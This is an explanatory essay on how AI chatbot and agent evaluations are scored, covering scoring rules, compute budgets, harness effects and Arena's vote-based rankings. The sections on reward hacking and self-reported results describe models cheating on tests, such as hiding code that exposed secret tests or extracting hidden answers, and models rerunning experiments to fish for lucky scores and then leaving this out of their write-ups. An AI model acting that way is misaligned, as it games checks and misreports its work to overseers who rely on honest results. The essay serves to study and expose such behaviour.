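DeepSWE-preview could truthfully have a score of 16%, 34% or 53% on the same tasks, depending on the rule for counting a task as solved. The choice of rule can also reverse a ranking. Suppose system A always solves 60 of 100 tasks and never the other 40, while system B has a 50% chance on each attempt at any task. With five attempts per task, B passes about 97% of tasks if one success is enough, 50% if most attempts must succeed and 3% if all five must. A scores 60% under all three rules.

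METR found that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. It would have passed about two-thirds of these tasks if one successful attempt were enough, and about one-third if every attempt had to succeed.

The right scoring rule depends on how the chatbot will be used. A company whose chatbot handles refunds needs it to be right every time, since each customer gets only one answer. A programmer who can run a full set of tests on five proposed fixes may need only one good fix, but must be able to recognise it, and tests sometimes accept bad fixes. A score for "at least one correct" shows what a system could achieve if it always picked a correct answer when it had produced one, so it is not comparable with a rival's score for a single answer.

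### Unequal budgets

Extra attempts use extra computing, and so does letting a model work for longer on one attempt. OpenAI cites an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI ran models on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks where a model tries to carry out an attack. Raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the higher limit.

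If a developer had tested an old system with the smaller budget and a new one with the larger, the new system could have looked much better without being any more capable. The AISI result also means a low score may reflect the budget limit more than the model's ability. OpenAI recommends describing such a score as performance under a particular harness and budget, and as a lower bound on what the system can do.

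A fair test compares a product that combines five answers with a single model given about five times its usual computing. That model could reason for longer, or answer five times and return its most frequent answer. If the combined system beats only a single quick answer, we know that extra computing helps, but not that combining different models is a good way to use it.

Testers can give each system the same number of tokens, the same amount of money or the same time, and the choice can change the result. A token from a large model costs more than one from a small model, while five models running in parallel may take no longer than one. A company with a fixed monthly budget should compare systems at equal cost. Equal time may matter more to someone waiting for an answer on the phone.

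OpenAI also suggests reporting the expected cost per success when a system can try repeatedly. Suppose one system costs $1 per attempt and succeeds 20% of the time, while another costs $8 and succeeds 80% of the time. If each attempt has the same chance of success, the first costs $5 per success on average and the second $10. The first system is the better buy despite its much lower success rate, provided the user can recognise a success and failed attempts do no harm.

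### Successes that should not count

A system can pass a task by exploiting a flaw in the test, which researchers call reward hacking. Rerunning the test may not expose this, because the system may exploit the same flaw every time.

METR's results show how much reward hacking can inflate a score. METR measures a system's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert time, that the system has a 50% chance of completing. It estimates this by fitting a curve that predicts the system's chance of success from the length of the task. OpenAI reports that METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours after METR corrected for these.

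The problem was worse in a later evaluation. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same harness. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted such attempts:

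| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

None of these treatments is fully satisfactory. Counting the attempts as successes rewards the cheating. Counting them as failures, METR's usual rule, may underrate a model that could have done some of the tasks honestly. Leaving them out left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. The tasks were also too short for such a capable model and could not give reliable estimates above about 16 hours. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR released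 an update with much longer tasks in November 2026.

METR looks for cheating by searching the records of its runs for keywords and having language models flag suspicious runs. Staff also flag runs by hand, and several people review the flagged runs before METR changes any scores. METR also checks whether the model had enough tokens to finish, since a low limit can make it fail a task it might have completed. The whole evaluation, including these checks, usually takes at least one or two weeks.

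A model can also pass a test without cheating if the answer is in its training data or on the web. In most of their early runs in Liu and Han's study, some models with web access downloaded the published fix for the bug they were supposed to solve. New or private tasks reduce this risk.

### When AI systems report their own results

AI systems now run experiments and write up the results, and they can make the same mistakes as human researchers. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises a study in which Epoch AI tested this. Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours each on GPUs, the chips used to train AI, to invent a technique for improving a model after its initial training. The technique had to beat a strong existing method. Epoch AI then compared their gains with those of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method, invented by humans,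 in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither system had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

Both systems reported inflated results. When they struggled to make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs, which gave a useless method more chances to get a lucky score. Their records show that they recognised this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (versions of the model saved during training). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some of the measures, and Sol's did not mention them at all. Both also overstated how original their methods were. Epoch AI could not tell how much of this was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion.

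Epoch AI checked Fable 5's technique and found that it did not improve performance. Sol's technique achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous assessment, but it made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared the methods after similar training times and counted only the legitimate part of Sol's method, the figure fell to 15%.

Two newer systems had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, but its write-up did not mention that it had done so. Its records showed that it had searched the starting code for the name "SDPO". Without those records, a reader might have concluded that Astra was better at inventing methods, but Epoch AI believes that its higher score came mostly from memory. The study shows that someone has to check the experiments behind a write-up, including the runs that the write-up leaves out. It covers only one invention,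 so it cannot show how often AI systems overstate their work.

### Checks for a claimed improvement

- Rerun both systems with nothing changed. An improvement no larger than the usual difference between reruns needs more runs or more tasks.
- Give both systems the same budget, and state whether it is equal in tokens, money or time.
- Compare a combined system with the strongest single model, and tune that model with the same care.
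- Take the final score from tasks that nobody used to choose or tune either system, and that the models are unlikely to have seen.
- Inspect the successes, especially on the hardest tasks, and report how much the score changes without the doubtful ones.

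## How much the harness changes the result

A chatbot's score depends on both the model and the harness, though leaderboards usually list scores by model name. The harness has little effect on a short exam question, but on a long task it controls what the model sees at every step and what happens to its output. Researchers have reached opposite conclusions about how much this matters. In one controlled experiment, changing the harness moved scores far more than changing the model, while in another it usually made about as much difference as rerunning the same test.

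### The case for the harness

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that the harness often matters more than the model. Their Binding Constraint Thesis applies to long tasks and leading models of similar ability, where they expect scores to vary about as much between harnesses as between models, and often more. They conclude that readers cannot use published scores to compare models on such tasks unless the testers disclose the harness.

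Their reasoning comes from control engineering. A model carries nothing from one step to the next except what the harness includes in its input. When a command fails, the model can fix the mistake only if the harness passes the error back, and when the record of a task grows too long, the harness controls what gets cut. A better model may make fewer mistakes, but on this view it cannot make up for missing feedback when it does make one.

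Later evidence supports part of this. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined 192 failure signals in ten pairs of runs, each with the same model and task in two different harnesses. The model itself began the response in 180 cases, so recovery depends partly on the model. But the harness often determined whether the model received any sign of the failure. One harness, PI, sets no default time limit on commands, and 34 runs got stuck in a final command that never finished or returned an error.

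Zhang and colleagues also collected published cases in which the same model's score changed considerably with the harness. On SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of long programming tasks, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of one another in a shared harness. Moving one of them, Claude Opus 4.5, to Anthropic's Claude Code raised its score by 9.5 points, from 45.9% to 55.4%. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI found that switching harnesses changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15.

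The largest gaps come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests combinations of models and harnesses on nine benchmarks. On a smaller version of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-Agent, a harness made for programming, and 34% in the project's general-purpose harness. GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%, and the gap for o4-mini was nearly 48 points. Comparing a specialist harness with a general one doesn't help much in choosing between two good programming harnesses. Different teams built the harnesses in these examples, with different budgets, so we can't tell from the published scores which features mattered.

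### Three models in three harnesses

Zhang and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment. They gave 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified to GLM-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 in three harnesses, and ran each combination twice. Their minimal harness shows the model its whole history and raw error messages, and never retries a failed tool. The improved harness summarises old steps, brings back relevant ones, offers fewer tools and retries temporary failures. The full harness adds a check at every step, looks for repeated actions and can return to an earlier saved state. All three allow 50 steps per task.

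| Tasks solved (%) | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 | 59.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 | 57.2 |
| **Average** | 53.2 | 58.0 | 63.2 | 58.1 |

Moving from the minimal to the full harness raised GLM-5.1's score by 13.0 points and the other two models' scores by 8.5 points each. Within any one harness, the best and worst models were only 2.5 to 5.0 points apart.

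A variance decomposition divides these differences among their sources. It treats each score as a sum:

score = overall average + model effect + harness effect + interaction

The model effect is the model's average minus the overall average, and the harness effect is calculated the same way. The interaction is how much better or worse a particular model and harness do together than their averages predict. For Kimi K2.6 in the improved harness, the predicted score is 58.1 − 0.9 − 0.1 = 57.1. The actual score was 59.0, so the interaction is +1.9.

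Squaring each effect and averaging over the nine scores gives a variance of 16.67 for the harness, 1.81 for the interaction and 0.56 for the model, in squared percentage points. The harness therefore accounts for 88% of the variation in the table, the interaction for 9% and the model for 3%.

Zhang and colleagues calculate their ratio of 7.8 slightly differently. They divide the variance across harnesses, averaged over the three models (18.48), by the variance across models, averaged over the harnesses (2.37). Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) prove in *MedicalHarness* that both averages include the interaction. Here 18.48 is 16.67 + 1.81, and 2.37 is 0.56 + 1.81, so about three-quarters of the apparent variation between models is interaction.

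### How solid the ratio is

With only 100 tasks, a score near 58% has a standard error of about 4.9 points after one run. Much of this error cancels when the models attempt the same tasks, so variation between reruns is a fairer measure of the noise. Bjarnason and colleagues found a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks, which corresponds to about 3.4 points on 100 tasks, or 2.4 points for an average of two runs. With that much noise, three equally good models would show an average variance of about 3.75 by chance. The measured variance between models was 2.37, so the experiment gives no clear evidence that the models differ.

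The harness effect is much more certain. The average score rose by 10 points from the minimal to the full harness, about five times the standard error under the same assumption. The ratio of 7.8 is therefore a real difference divided by one that may be mostly noise, so it could easily have been several times larger or smaller.

However, the two runs of each combination never differed by more than a point. If reruns were really that steady, chance would not explain the differences between the models. But such close agreement is surprising. When Liu and Han reran configurations on 445 SWE-bench Verified tasks, 6% to 13% of the outcomes changed. Even if only 7% of outcomes changed each time, all nine pairs of runs would agree to within a point in fewer than one in a thousand experiments.

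Zhang and colleagues also count how often two models swap places between two harnesses, and find six swaps in nine comparisons. Six is the maximum possible with three harnesses, but three equally good models ranked at random would produce six swaps about 47% of the time. Some of the swaps also depend on tiny leads, such as Kimi K2.6's lead over GPT-5.4 in the improved harness, which was half a point, or one success in 200 attempts.

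The choice of models and harnesses matters as much as the noise. Zhang and colleagues picked three models with nearly equal scores on a programming leaderboard, between 44.6 and 45.4, and designed the harnesses to differ in the features their theory treats as important. Without the minimal harness, the ratio falls from 7.8 to 3.3. Taking 20 points off each of Kimi's scores, to imitate a weaker model, would lower the ratio to about 0.2. Zhang and colleagues do not claim that 7.8 holds elsewhere, and they accept that "comparable" still needs a better definition.

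### Finished harnesses against reruns

Liu and Han tested Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, three harnesses that programmers already use. Claude Code and OpenCode have special tools for working with files and shorten the history automatically, while mini-SWE-agent gives the model only a command line. Seven models attempted 45 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified in all three harnesses, and four of the models also attempted 447 of the remaining tasks. Liu and Han reran at least one configuration unchanged for every model, so they could compare the effect of changing the harness with the effect of a rerun.

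Liu and Han had to discard the early runs in which models with web access had downloaded published fixes. DeepSeek and Qwen models had done so in 312 of 439 attempts (71%), and Claude models in 4 of 445. The DeepSeek and Qwen models passed in 96% of the attempts where they downloaded the fix, compared with 71% of those where they never used the network. A harness with a better web tool could have scored highest on such a test by making the fixes easier to find. Liu and Han reran everything with the web blocked.

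No harness was consistently best. On the hard tasks, the three harnesses' average scores across the seven models were within 1.5 points of one another. On the larger set, Liu and Han compared two harnesses running the same model twelve times. In eight of these comparisons, the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lay within 5 points of zero. Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points across the four models, with an interval from −0.9 to +1.2.

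Liu and Han also counted how many hard tasks changed from pass to fail, or the reverse, between two runs:

| What changed between the runs | Median share of outcomes that changed |
|---|---:|
| Nothing | 13% |
| The harness | 13% |
| The model | 26% |

Most of these changes cancel out, so the overall score moves less. The harnesses also did not seem to specialise in particular tasks. There were 12 cases where two harnesses disagreed on a task in both of two runs, and the same harness won both times in only 5 of them.

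A harness effect can appear by chance. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, all three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of one another in the first run. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant gap. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant. A team that had done only the second run could have reported that OpenCode was the better harness.

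Two differences were harder to dismiss. With Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, OpenCode trailed the other harnesses by 8 to 9 points, probably because of a limit on response length. Claude Code asks the model to continue when it reaches the limit, but OpenCode does not, and it lost 33 attempts that ended this way. Yet with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points, solving 27 tasks in each of two runs against 21 and 20. On the larger set, the same model's scores in these two harnesses were less than 2 points apart. Neither result would have reliably predicted how the harnesses compare with another model, or even on another set of tasks.

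The harness had a larger effect on cost than on success rate. With GLM-5.3-Flash on the hard tasks, Claude Code cost three to four times as much per attempt as OpenCode. It succeeded in 41 of 90 attempts, compared with 36 for OpenCode, a difference too small to count as a clear gain. With Claude Opus 5.5, the most expensive harness cost only 8% more than the cheapest.

Part of the cost comes from the instructions and tool descriptions that a harness sends with every step. These take about 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent. But the harness with the shortest instructions doesn't always use the fewest tokens. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent averaged 141 steps per task and Claude Code 104. Because each step sends the history again, mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens.

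*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found the same pattern with two models, three harnesses and 50 tasks. Pass rates for the same model differed by 0 to 8 points between harnesses, and most of the gaps were statistically indistinguishable from zero. However, OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. It may not cost 40 times as much, since many of those tokens may be repeated history, which providers often discount. For example, DeepSeek charged about 3% of the normal input price for repeated text in Liu and Han's study.

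### Evidence from other grids

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, compared three models that anyone can download in three finished harnesses. They used the 642 tasks of a repaired version of SWE-bench Pro and divided up the variance in whether each attempt succeeded:

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---:|
| Which task it was | 31.7% |
| Model | 2.65% |
| Harness | 0.29% |
| Interaction of model and harness | 0.36% |
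| Everything else, including chance | 65.0% |

These shares are not directly comparable with the 88% for the harness in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, which divided up the variation in average scores. Averaging removes the differences between tasks and most of the luck. The ratio of model to harness can still be compared, and here the model accounted for nine times as much variation as the harness. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 scored above 95% in every harness, so they had little room to vary. The weakest model, Inkling, scored 84.1% in PI and 91.6% in OpenCode.

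Harnesses made more difference on varied office and programming work. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) ran ten models in seven harnesses on 274 tasks, with partial credit for partly finished work. The gap between a model's best and worst harness was 5.0 to 9.5 points for nine of the models. For Qwen3.8-27B it was 39.2 points, from 25.9 in Goose to 65.1 in OpenCode. No harness was best for all ten models. The study ran each combination only once, so luck may explain part of the smaller gaps, but it cannot plausibly explain a gap of 39 points.

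*PolyWorkBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in four harnesses on 67 office tasks, many of which mix several languages. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 92.3 out of 100 in Claude Code and 69.8 in OpenAI's Codex, while GLM-5.1 scored between 78.1 and 79.0 in all four harnesses. Each score is the best of up to three complete runs, so it is probably too high. When Li and colleagues instead took the best attempt at each task, Claude Opus 4.8's gap between Claude Code and Codex shrank from 22.5 points to 14.1. Some of the gap therefore came from tasks that the model could do in Codex, but not reliably.

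The most carefully planned comparison is *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026). Starace published the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting any data. GAIA is a benchmark of general research tasks that involve browsing the web and reading files. Starace ran five models in three harnesses: a simple loop of thinking and acting, one that writes a plan before acting, and one that divides the work between a planner, an actor and a rater. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% in the simple loop and 84% with the planner, actor and rater.

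That 28-point gap probably overstates the value of dividing up the work. The simple loop had a different web tool and no text editor, so the tools may explain part of the gap. The two planning harnesses had the same tools, and Claude Opus 4.7 gained about equally from both. The 28-point figure also leaves out attempts that failed because of a fault in the connection to Anthropic's software. If those attempts count as wrong answers, the gap is 14 points. Starace considers the larger figure the corrected one, but the excluded attempts may have involved harder questions. For GPT-5.5, which the fault did not affect, the gap was 6 points.

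### Why the results differ

Zhang and colleagues' calculation can also be applied to the scores from the other grids. A ratio above 1 means scores varied more between harnesses than between models.

| Study | Tasks | Models × harnesses | Ratio |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Zhang and colleagues | Programming | 3 × 3 | 7.8 |
| The same, without the minimal harness | Programming | 3 × 2 | 3.3 |
| Yao and colleagues, eight best models | Office work and programming | 8 × 7 | 0.96 |
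| Li and colleagues | Multilingual office work | 8 × 4 | 0.68 |
| Yao and colleagues, all models | Office work and programming | 10 × 7 | 0.55 |
| Dan and colleagues | Programming | 3 × 3 | 0.22 |
| Wang and colleagues | Four kinds of medical work | 5 × 5 | 0.18 to 0.64 |

The range of models tested explains part of the disagreement. The eight best models in Harness-Bench had average scores within 5 points of one another, and among them the harness mattered about as much as the model. Adding two weaker models cut the ratio of the harness's effect to the model's effect to 0.55. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which covers many benchmarks and allows for their difficulty, puts the gap between the best and worst models at 0.451 on a scale of raw scores, and the gap between the best and worst harnesses at 0.087. A buyer choosing among a few leading models has reason to take the Binding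 Constraint Thesis seriously, but it does not follow that a weak model in a good harness will match a strong one.

The range of harnesses has the same effect in reverse. Zhang and colleagues included a harness that lacks features finished products usually have. Such a feature can be essential for some tasks and irrelevant to others. Wang and colleagues tested this by switching off the automatic summaries in their own harness. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's success rate on long browser tasks fell from 44% to about 5%, because the history outgrew the space available in 67 of 72 attempts. On clinical calculations, which take fewer steps, the change made no clear difference. When Wang and colleagues tested finished harnesses with the models' normal limits, the harnesses summarised in only 2% to 5% of attempts.

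A harness can also score badly because it is poorly connected to the benchmark. Liu and Han cite a study in which the same harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter (the software that connects it to the benchmark) and 73.4% with a complete one. In the medical study, harnesses often differed more in whether they delivered an answer than in how good their answers were. The share of attempts with a usable answer differed by up to 54 points, while scores on questions that every harness had answered usually differed by only 2 to 6 points. Missing answers matter to customers, but a small fix to the software might remove much of the gap.

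The remaining disagreement comes largely from how well particular models and harnesses fit each other. The clearest example is in *Finding the Right Fit*, which includes 63 hard command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4:

| Tasks solved out of 63 | OpenHands | PI |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5 | 36 | 19 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 31 | 38 |

Claude led by 8 percentage points in OpenHands and trailed by 30 in PI. Its five-task lead in OpenHands could be luck, since each task counted only once, but the 38-point swing between the harnesses is too large to be luck. The run records suggest the swing occurred because PI leaves the model to manage its own commands, and GPT-6 Astra set a time limit on most of them. Kimi K3 often sent incomplete editing commands, and OpenHands, which stops a run after the same action fails repeatedly, ended 48 of Kimi K3's runs for this reason. Kimi K3 did best on all three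 of the study's benchmarks in openJiuwen, a harness that catches more of these errors.

The company that makes a model does not always offer the best harness for it. In the same study, Claude Code was the best harness for Claude Opus 5 on two benchmarks, but OpenHands did better on Terminal-Bench 4. OpenAI's Codex was never the best harness for GPT-6 Astra, though it was always less than 5 points behind.

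It is unclear whether harnesses will matter less as models improve. In Harness-Bench, models with higher average scores varied less between harnesses, with a correlation of −0.76. Starace had predicted the same pattern and found it for Anthropic's models on the easier GAIA questions. On the harder questions, the strongest of those models had the largest gap between harnesses. A capable model may need little help with routine work but still benefit from a good harness on tasks at the limit of its ability.

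### One fixed harness or a full grid

A reader can judge any of these comparisons only if the testers describe the harness. Zhang and colleagues propose a standard form for this, which they call a Harness Card. It has seven parts:

- **Execution:** where the program runs, and its limits on time and steps.
- **Tools:** which tools the model has and how it receives errors.
- **Context:** how much history the model sees and how the harness shortens it.
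- **Scheduling:** when the harness retries, delegates or stops.
- **Observability:** what records the harness keeps.
- **Verification:** which checks it makes on the work.
- **Governance:** what the model may do without permission.

The card for the full harness, for example, lists limits of 50 steps and 120 seconds per step, a history of 32,000 tokens, and three attempts at a failed tool call. Cards like this show how harnesses differ, but not which difference changed the score.

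Zhang and colleagues accept two designs for comparing models. The simpler one is a controlled comparison that runs every model in the same harness. It needs only one configuration per model, but it shows only which model is best in that harness. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra would have ranked in opposite orders in PI and OpenHands. Epoch AI recommends mini-SWE-agent as the shared harness for programming tests. *When Agents Fail* (2026) suggests a way to choose a harness by comparing each model's score in it with the model's score in its own best harness. Of the harnesses it covers, OpenCode came closest overall to the models' best scores, with similar results for all three models.

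The other design is a full grid, in which every model runs in every harness on the same tasks. The smallest grid has two models and two harnesses, like the Terminal-Bench 4 table above. It can separate the average effect of the model from that of the harness and show whether the better model depends on the harness. To measure the interaction, which is how much the harness changes one model's lead over the other, the tester subtracts the lead in the second harness from the lead in the first. Claude led by 7.9 points in OpenHands and trailed by 30.2 in PI, so the difference is 38.1 points. A difference near zero would mean that the harness hardly affects the comparison.

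Each combination also needs at least one rerun, because an interaction seen in a single run could be luck. Zhang and colleagues paid about $216 for all 18 runs of their grid, but harder tasks can cost much more. Claude Opus 5 in PI cost about $20 per task on Terminal-Bench 4, or nearly $1,300 for a single run. Even a large grid's variance shares apply only to the models and harnesses in it, not to harnesses in general. A company can still use a grid to decide, for example, which of three models and two harnesses to use for its own work.

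## How human votes and AI judges rank chatbots

A benchmark needs right answers, or at least a program that can check the work. Many requests to chatbots, such as a wedding speech or advice about a difficult colleague, have neither. Testers can compare chatbots on these requests by asking people which answer they prefer, or by asking another AI.

The best-known ranking by public vote is Arena, which began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and later became LMArena. On November 22, 2026, its text leaderboard covered 427 models and 9.2 million votes (Arena, 2026).

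### From a vote to a rating

A visitor types a prompt, and Arena sends it to two models. Their answers appear side by side without names, and the visitor votes for the better one or declares a tie. Arena counts only votes cast before it reveals the names.

Arena discards about 10% of votes because too many people sent the same prompt, and up to 4% because the visitor tried to make the models reveal who they were, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). Since September 2025, it has also removed votes from people who seem to vote arbitrarily.

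Simply counting wins would reward a model for meeting weak opponents. Arena instead fits a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each chatbot a rating R and predicts the result of any pairing from the difference between two ratings. On the Elo scale, familiar from chess, the formula is:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

If A leads by 20 points, the exponent is −0.05, 10 to that power is 0.891, and 1/(1 + 0.891) is 0.529, so A should win about 53% of the votes.

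| Lead in points | Expected share of votes |
|---:|---:|
| 7 | 51% |
| 20 | 53% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 400 | 91% |

The software adjusts all the ratings together until the predictions fit the recorded votes as closely as possible. Two models' ratings can therefore be compared even if voters never judged those models against each other. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, the formula predicts that A will beat C 76% of the time.

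That prediction depends on one number being enough to describe a model, which is only roughly true. In mid-November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first on the text leaderboard and fourth on the web page building leaderboard, while Claude Fable 5.2 ranked seventh for text and first for web pages.

### Which leads the votes support

Arena's scores come with margins of error. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese weekly summary, reprints them with the vote counts. It lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 1,527 points, plus or minus 10, from 4,262 votes, and Gemini 4 Argon at 1,520 points, plus or minus 5, from 27,193 votes.

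Combining the two margins in the same way as the standard errors of two separate benchmark scores gives Carbon's lead a margin of about 11 points. This is an approximation because it treats the two errors as independent. It also assumes 95% intervals, the level used in the example for LMArena's published rating code, *arena rank*.

| Comparison, November 16–22, 2026 | Lead | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
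| Gemini 4 Carbon over Gemini 4 Argon | 7 | −4 to 18 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon over Muse Wonder | 16 | 4 to 28 |
| Gemini 4 Argon over Muse Wonder | 9 | 1 to 17 |
| Muse Wonder over Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 | −3 to 13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (5th) over Claude Opus 4.7 (10th) | 5 | −2 to 12 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon over Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 | 15 to 37 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 over Kimi K3 (22nd) | 13 | 7 to 19 |

The votes do not show which Gemini model is first or how the six Claude models in fifth to tenth place should be ordered. They do support Carbon's lead over all six, but a 26-point lead means winning only 54% of the votes.

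When two models are closely matched, the margin of error on each model's rating is roughly 680 divided by the square root of the number of votes that model received. Two models seven points apart would therefore each need about 19,000 votes for the confidence interval on the lead to exclude zero, and Carbon had less than a quarter of that number.

A few votes can also change the order. If 43 of Carbon's wins (1% of its votes) against opponents of similar strength became losses, its lead over Argon would disappear. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, searched older Arena data for the most influential votes and found that removing two of about 57,000 changed which model ranked first. Removing two at random would almost never do this. The result mainly shows that the top two models were practically tied.

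Deliberate manipulation is a more serious worry. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) simulated vote rigging with about 1.7 million past votes and found that a few hundred rigged votes could raise a model's rank. Someone who wants to rig votes has to work out which model wrote each answer. This is one reason to discard conversations in which users ask the models their names.

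### What the votes reward

A vote records which answer the person who wrote the prompt preferred at that moment. The voter may not have checked the facts or tried the advice. Arena's visitors also choose to take part, and their prompts may be very different from the questions a company's customers ask.

Surge AI examined 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one example, the winning answer contained an invented claim about *The Wizard of Oz*. Surge sells human-labelled data, so it has a commercial interest in showing that free votes are flawed, and its reviewers' judgments may also reflect their own tastes.

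Careless voting alone would narrow the gaps between chatbots but not change their order. If careful voters preferred A to B 60% of the time, but half of the actual voters chose at random, A would still win 55% of the votes. Its lead would shrink from 70 rating points to 35, and Arena would need more votes to detect it. A preference that voters share for something other than quality is worse, because it can put chatbots in the wrong order, and more votes would only make that order look more certain.

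Length is the best-documented preference of this kind. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the group that then ran the leaderboard, introduced a correction called style control. It adds the differences in style between the two answers to the Bradley-Terry calculation, so that the software can estimate how much of a win to credit to style and how much to the model. For length, the difference is:

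(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

On this measure, answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33, although both pairs are 20 tokens apart. LMSYS then put length and three kinds of formatting on a common scale, and the coefficients were 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold type. If two models are equally strong, one extra unit of length on that scale raises the longer answer's chance of winning from 50% to 56%.

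The correction lowered GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, and raised Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th.

Style control can also remove credit that a model deserves. A worked explanation makes a maths answer both longer and better, and the calculation can't separate the effect of the length from that of the explanation on people's votes. LMSYS acknowledged this and proposed randomised trials. The effects of style also depend on the task. In August 2025, Arena found that they were different for web search, and went back to the ordinary calculation on that leaderboard while it studied them.

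Tone also matters, though apparently less than length. For *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025), Chen, Chiang and colleagues had an AI model label the tone of Arena answers. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, though some of that may be because the models that gave more positive answers were also better or wrote more. When the calculation also accounted for model, length and formatting, the coefficient for a very positive tone was 0.029, against 0.238 for length. Emojis made almost no difference.

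These labels measured enthusiasm, not confidence. Surge's example suggests that a confident false answer can win, but we can't tell from one example how often this happens. In July 2026, Arena launched a leaderboard that accounts for factual accuracy as well as preference.

### "The Leaderboard Illusion" and Arena's reply

A company that can test many versions of a model on Arena can learn what voters like before it releases one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued that Arena had given a few large companies far more opportunity to do this than everyone else. They examined 2 million battles (Arena's word for these pairings) involving 243 models from 42 providers. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard.

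"The Leaderboard Illusion" is best known for identifying 27 anonymous models that Meta tested privately between January and March 2025, before it released Llama 4, and 10 that Google tested in the same period. A company could look at all the results and publish only the best, which would inflate its ranking in the same way as picking the highest of many benchmark scores.

To see how much this could matter, they submitted two identical copies of one Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

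Singh and colleagues also found large differences in how often models appeared. At its peak, a single OpenAI or Google model took part in 34% of a day's battles, compared with 3.3% for the startup Reka. Over the whole period, OpenAI received an estimated 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%. The 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%. Arena had also quietly stopped using 205 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired.

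More battles give a company more real prompts to train on. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks, so it had mostly become better at Arena-style questions.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed much of this. It pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and that an AI marks the answers, so a gain there is not a gain on the leaderboard. The two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so the difference between their scores could be due to chance. LMArena said that private testing was open to every provider and that its policy had been public since March 2024. It also said that Cohere had tested nine unreleased models in 2025, more than OpenAI or xAI, although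 four of Cohere's private models early that year were part of the study.

LMArena also objected to a figure of 8.8% for the share of open models, which it put at 40.9%. The dispute is mostly about which models count as open. Singh and colleagues' figure of 8.9% covers only fully open-source models, and adding their 29.7% for open-weight models gives 38.6%.

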